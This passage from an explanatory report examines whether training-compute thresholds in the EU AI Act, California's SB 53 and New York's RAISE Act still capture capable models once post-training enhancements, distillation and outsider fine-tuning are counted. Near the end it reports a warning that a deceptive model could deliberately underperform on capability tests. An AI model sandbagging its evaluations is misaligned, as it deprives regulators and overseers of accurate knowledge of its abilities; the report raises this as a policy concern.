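Terra presumably has a smaller base model than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI has published only its price, not its size. If Terra has half as many parameters and OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, the improvements made up for a twofold difference in pre-training compute, or about 0.15 of a generation. Better pre-training, better post-training and distillation from Sol could each have contributed. Customers could now get GPT-5.5's abilities for less, but OpenAI had also used the new methods on Sol, which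 it still sold as the more capable model.

GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 for a time in 2025 because OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5's larger base the new post-training. By mid-2026, however, the company was giving reasoning training to its large and small models together, and the smaller ones caught up only with the previous release. Sol's base was in turn well behind that of GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of the year.

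## What the evidence means for rules based on training compute

Heim and Koessler made their claim to help governments decide which AI models to regulate. Under a compute threshold, a developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on extra legal duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft.

Training compute is only a crude guide to a model's risk. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk, and none of these links is exact. But developers can estimate compute before they start training, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to find the few models that deserve closer testing. Most safety measures would then depend on the test results.

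They also argue that a training-compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model. This argument would fail if enhancements could replace several generations of pre-training, because a developer could then stay below the threshold and still build the kind of model that regulators worry about.

Post-training enhancements can undermine a compute threshold in two ways. A model that starts below the threshold may later gain the abilities the threshold was meant to cover. Post-training may also grow so large that pre-training compute no longer reflects the total compute used to train the model. Lawmakers have mostly addressed the second problem, but counting compute more fully does little about enhancements that use very little of it.

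### Finding the leaders or finding the danger

Regulators may want a training-compute threshold to identify the leading models, or to identify every model above a fixed level of danger. These aims depend on different versions of the claim that post-training enhancements can substitute for generations of pre-training compute.

A compute threshold can identify the most capable models if larger models stay ahead when all models have the same enhancements, as they mostly did in the experiments on chess and maths. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model. Such a threshold would continue to cover the most capable models however good enhancements became, as long as those models were among the largest.

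A fixed level of danger is harder to track. Suppose regulators decide that a model trained with *D* operations is dangerous with current enhancements. If new enhancements bring a further compute-equivalent gain of *g*, a smaller model can reach the same level, and the line has to fall:

new line = *D* / *g*

The EU's rules mainly concern the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission doesn't treat that level as fixed.

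California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines the two aims. It applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier might also pose such risks in future, which might require another law.

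Training compute has been a less reliable guide to which models are most capable than like-for-like comparisons suggest, because companies don't always give their largest models the best enhancements. By outside estimates, GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP), o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, while GPT-4.5 would be above both. California's threshold would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but missed smaller reasoning models that were better at many tasks.

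### How long a tenfold buffer lasts

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed starting protective measures below the level of ability considered dangerous, as a safety buffer for enhancements that nobody had developed yet. Heim and Koessler's buffer of about an order of magnitude applies the same idea to compute. It only has to cover later improvements, because they wanted regulators to judge models with existing enhancements included.

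Ho and Berg's central estimate implies that early reasoning training alone would have used up a tenfold buffer on some tasks. Anthropic informally estimates a threefold improvement each year, which would use up a tenfold buffer in about two years. Better pre-training methods would shorten that time.

A larger buffer would bring more developers under the rules. At 2024 prices, lowering a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP tenfold would cover training runs that cost about $700,000, and lowering it a hundredfold would cover runs that cost about $70,000, which many start-ups and universities can afford. Progress in methods therefore gives regulators a reason to lower the threshold, to keep covering models with the same abilities, and a reason to raise it, to spare smaller developers.

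### Which compute counts

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws described the effect of pre-training compute, so there was no evidence for a threshold based on pre-training and fine-tuning combined. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring compute again after each change would be very burdensome.

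The argument about size has weakened the most, because Cursor has since spent more compute on post-training than went into pre-training. Researchers have also begun to measure how pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) combine, though mostly in small experiments. The burden of repeated measurement is still a good reason not to count every minor update.

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release, as well as pre-training, toward the Act's compute threshold. The European Commission goes further in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat a provider's later development of a model, even after release, as part of the same model's life. A provider who expects to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model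 has crossed or will cross the threshold.

Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on RL. The model would fall below the EU's threshold by Heim and Koessler's count, but above it by the Commission's, which comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. However, providers can leave out:

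- training a reward model that scores answers
- training the teacher in distillation
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- research that helps only through what people learn from it

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a project spends. That would make it harder for developers to move costs into categories that aren't counted, but they would have to decide which earlier research to count toward each model.

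Under California's SB 53, the training compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications by the developer. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and nearly identical wording. In both states, most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

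The original version of New York's frontier AI law also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute to produce it cost more than $5 million. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators removed that clause when they amended the law. Counting only the compute used to train the distilled model leaves out the much larger teacher model, and it was the teacher that made DeepSeek's small models distilled from R1 so capable.

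### Enhancements by outsiders

Few companies can afford to pre-train a leading model, but far more people can enhance an existing one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and note that fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training, which would be under $5,000. Some enhancements by outsiders, such as turning a model into an agent, make it more useful for nearly everything, including criminal tasks like writing phishing emails. Others add one dangerous skill, for example by connecting the model to robotic equipment for making chemicals.

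The original developer may not know about later enhancements to a model, and can't undo them once people have downloaded the model's weights. Davidson and colleagues therefore argue that a safety assessment before release may need to consider what future enhancements could enable the model to do.

The Commission generally treats someone who modifies another company's model as its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the one above the 10²⁵ line, the new provider also takes on the duties for that class. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would similarly have covered fine-tuned versions of large models if the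 fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A third of the original model's training compute is far more than most enhancements need. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on R1's answers, one pass through 4 billion tokens would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the model's pre-training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications would reach a third, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But a company that took another's base model and did as much RL as Cursor did for Composer 1.5 would easily exceed the threshold.

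The rule is a reasonable way to separate large development projects from small ones, and it spares thousands of businesses that make minor changes, but it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. How much danger outsiders can add also depends on how much room for improvement the developer has left. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, outside scaffolding added little once OpenAI had done its own post-training. A base model with no post-training would leave outsiders more room.

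### A model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds an enhancement that uses another 1% of that compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 10 on programming and mathematics and 1 on everything else. The model is now as good at programming and mathematics as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its other abilities haven't changed.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Line | Does it catch the model? | With a tenfold buffer? |
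|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, at the EU's line | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 3.03 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Only if the Commission designates it | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 3.03 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | No | No |

Counting the enhancement's compute makes almost no difference, because the enhancement uses so little compute relative to its effect. If the developer instead used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on RL, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would then exceed the EU's threshold without a buffer, but it would still fall below the threshold if only pre-training compute counted.

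A buffer would lower the EU's threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and the American thresholds to 10²⁵. The American laws would still not cover the model, but this isn't necessarily a failure of the buffer, because even on its best tasks the model performs like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the level the original 10²⁶ threshold was meant to cover.

The EU's buffer would cover the model, along with every unenhanced model of the same size. That may be worthwhile if the gain is in hacking, but much less so if it is in school mathematics. A single compute threshold applies in the same way to a gain of 10 on dangerous tasks and a gain of 10 on harmless ones.

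An outsider would need 3 × 10²² FLOP to add the enhancement, which would cost about $21,000 at 2024 prices. Under the Commission's guidelines, the outsider would become the model's provider only if it used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The original developer wouldn't have to add the outsider's compute to its own total.

### Testing what models can do

Only a test of the enhanced model can reveal a gain like the one in this example. The same is true of gains from inference compute, which is not counted as training compute. McFadyen and colleagues raised scores on some tests just by giving models more tokens, which a user can do without changing the model.

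But tests are a poor replacement for the first filter. Developers can't run them before a model exists, but regulators may want security measures in place during training. Tests are expensive, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler also warn that a developer could choose favourable tests or make its model underperform, and that a deceptive model could underperform deliberately.

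They considered effective compute as a compromise, because it adjusts training compute for better methods, but advised against using it in regulation. One difficulty is that a model's effective compute depends on the task. In the example, it is 3 × 10²⁵ on programming and 3 × 10²⁴ on other tasks, so regulators would first have to agree on which tasks matter. OpenAI's proposed limits based on log-perplexity would capture improvements in pre-training but miss most gains from post-training and longer thinking.

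Heim and Koessler's plan already includes capability tests after the compute filter, and they want testers to use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out what a model can do. They suggest repeating the tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new family of models. The plan's weakness is that a model below the compute threshold may never be tested.

EU law partly addresses this problem. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The Commission could therefore designate the model in the example, but only if somebody notices it. The definitions of a frontier model in California and New York have no such provision. SB 53 only encourages developers to report serious incidents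 involving smaller models.

The EU can also change its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can amend it, and the recital calls for adding benchmarks and other indicators of ability. California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust SB 53 by regulation, one of several changes that a State Assembly analysis attributes to opposition to the bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and each year after. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this, and both criteria favour training compute over tests of ability.
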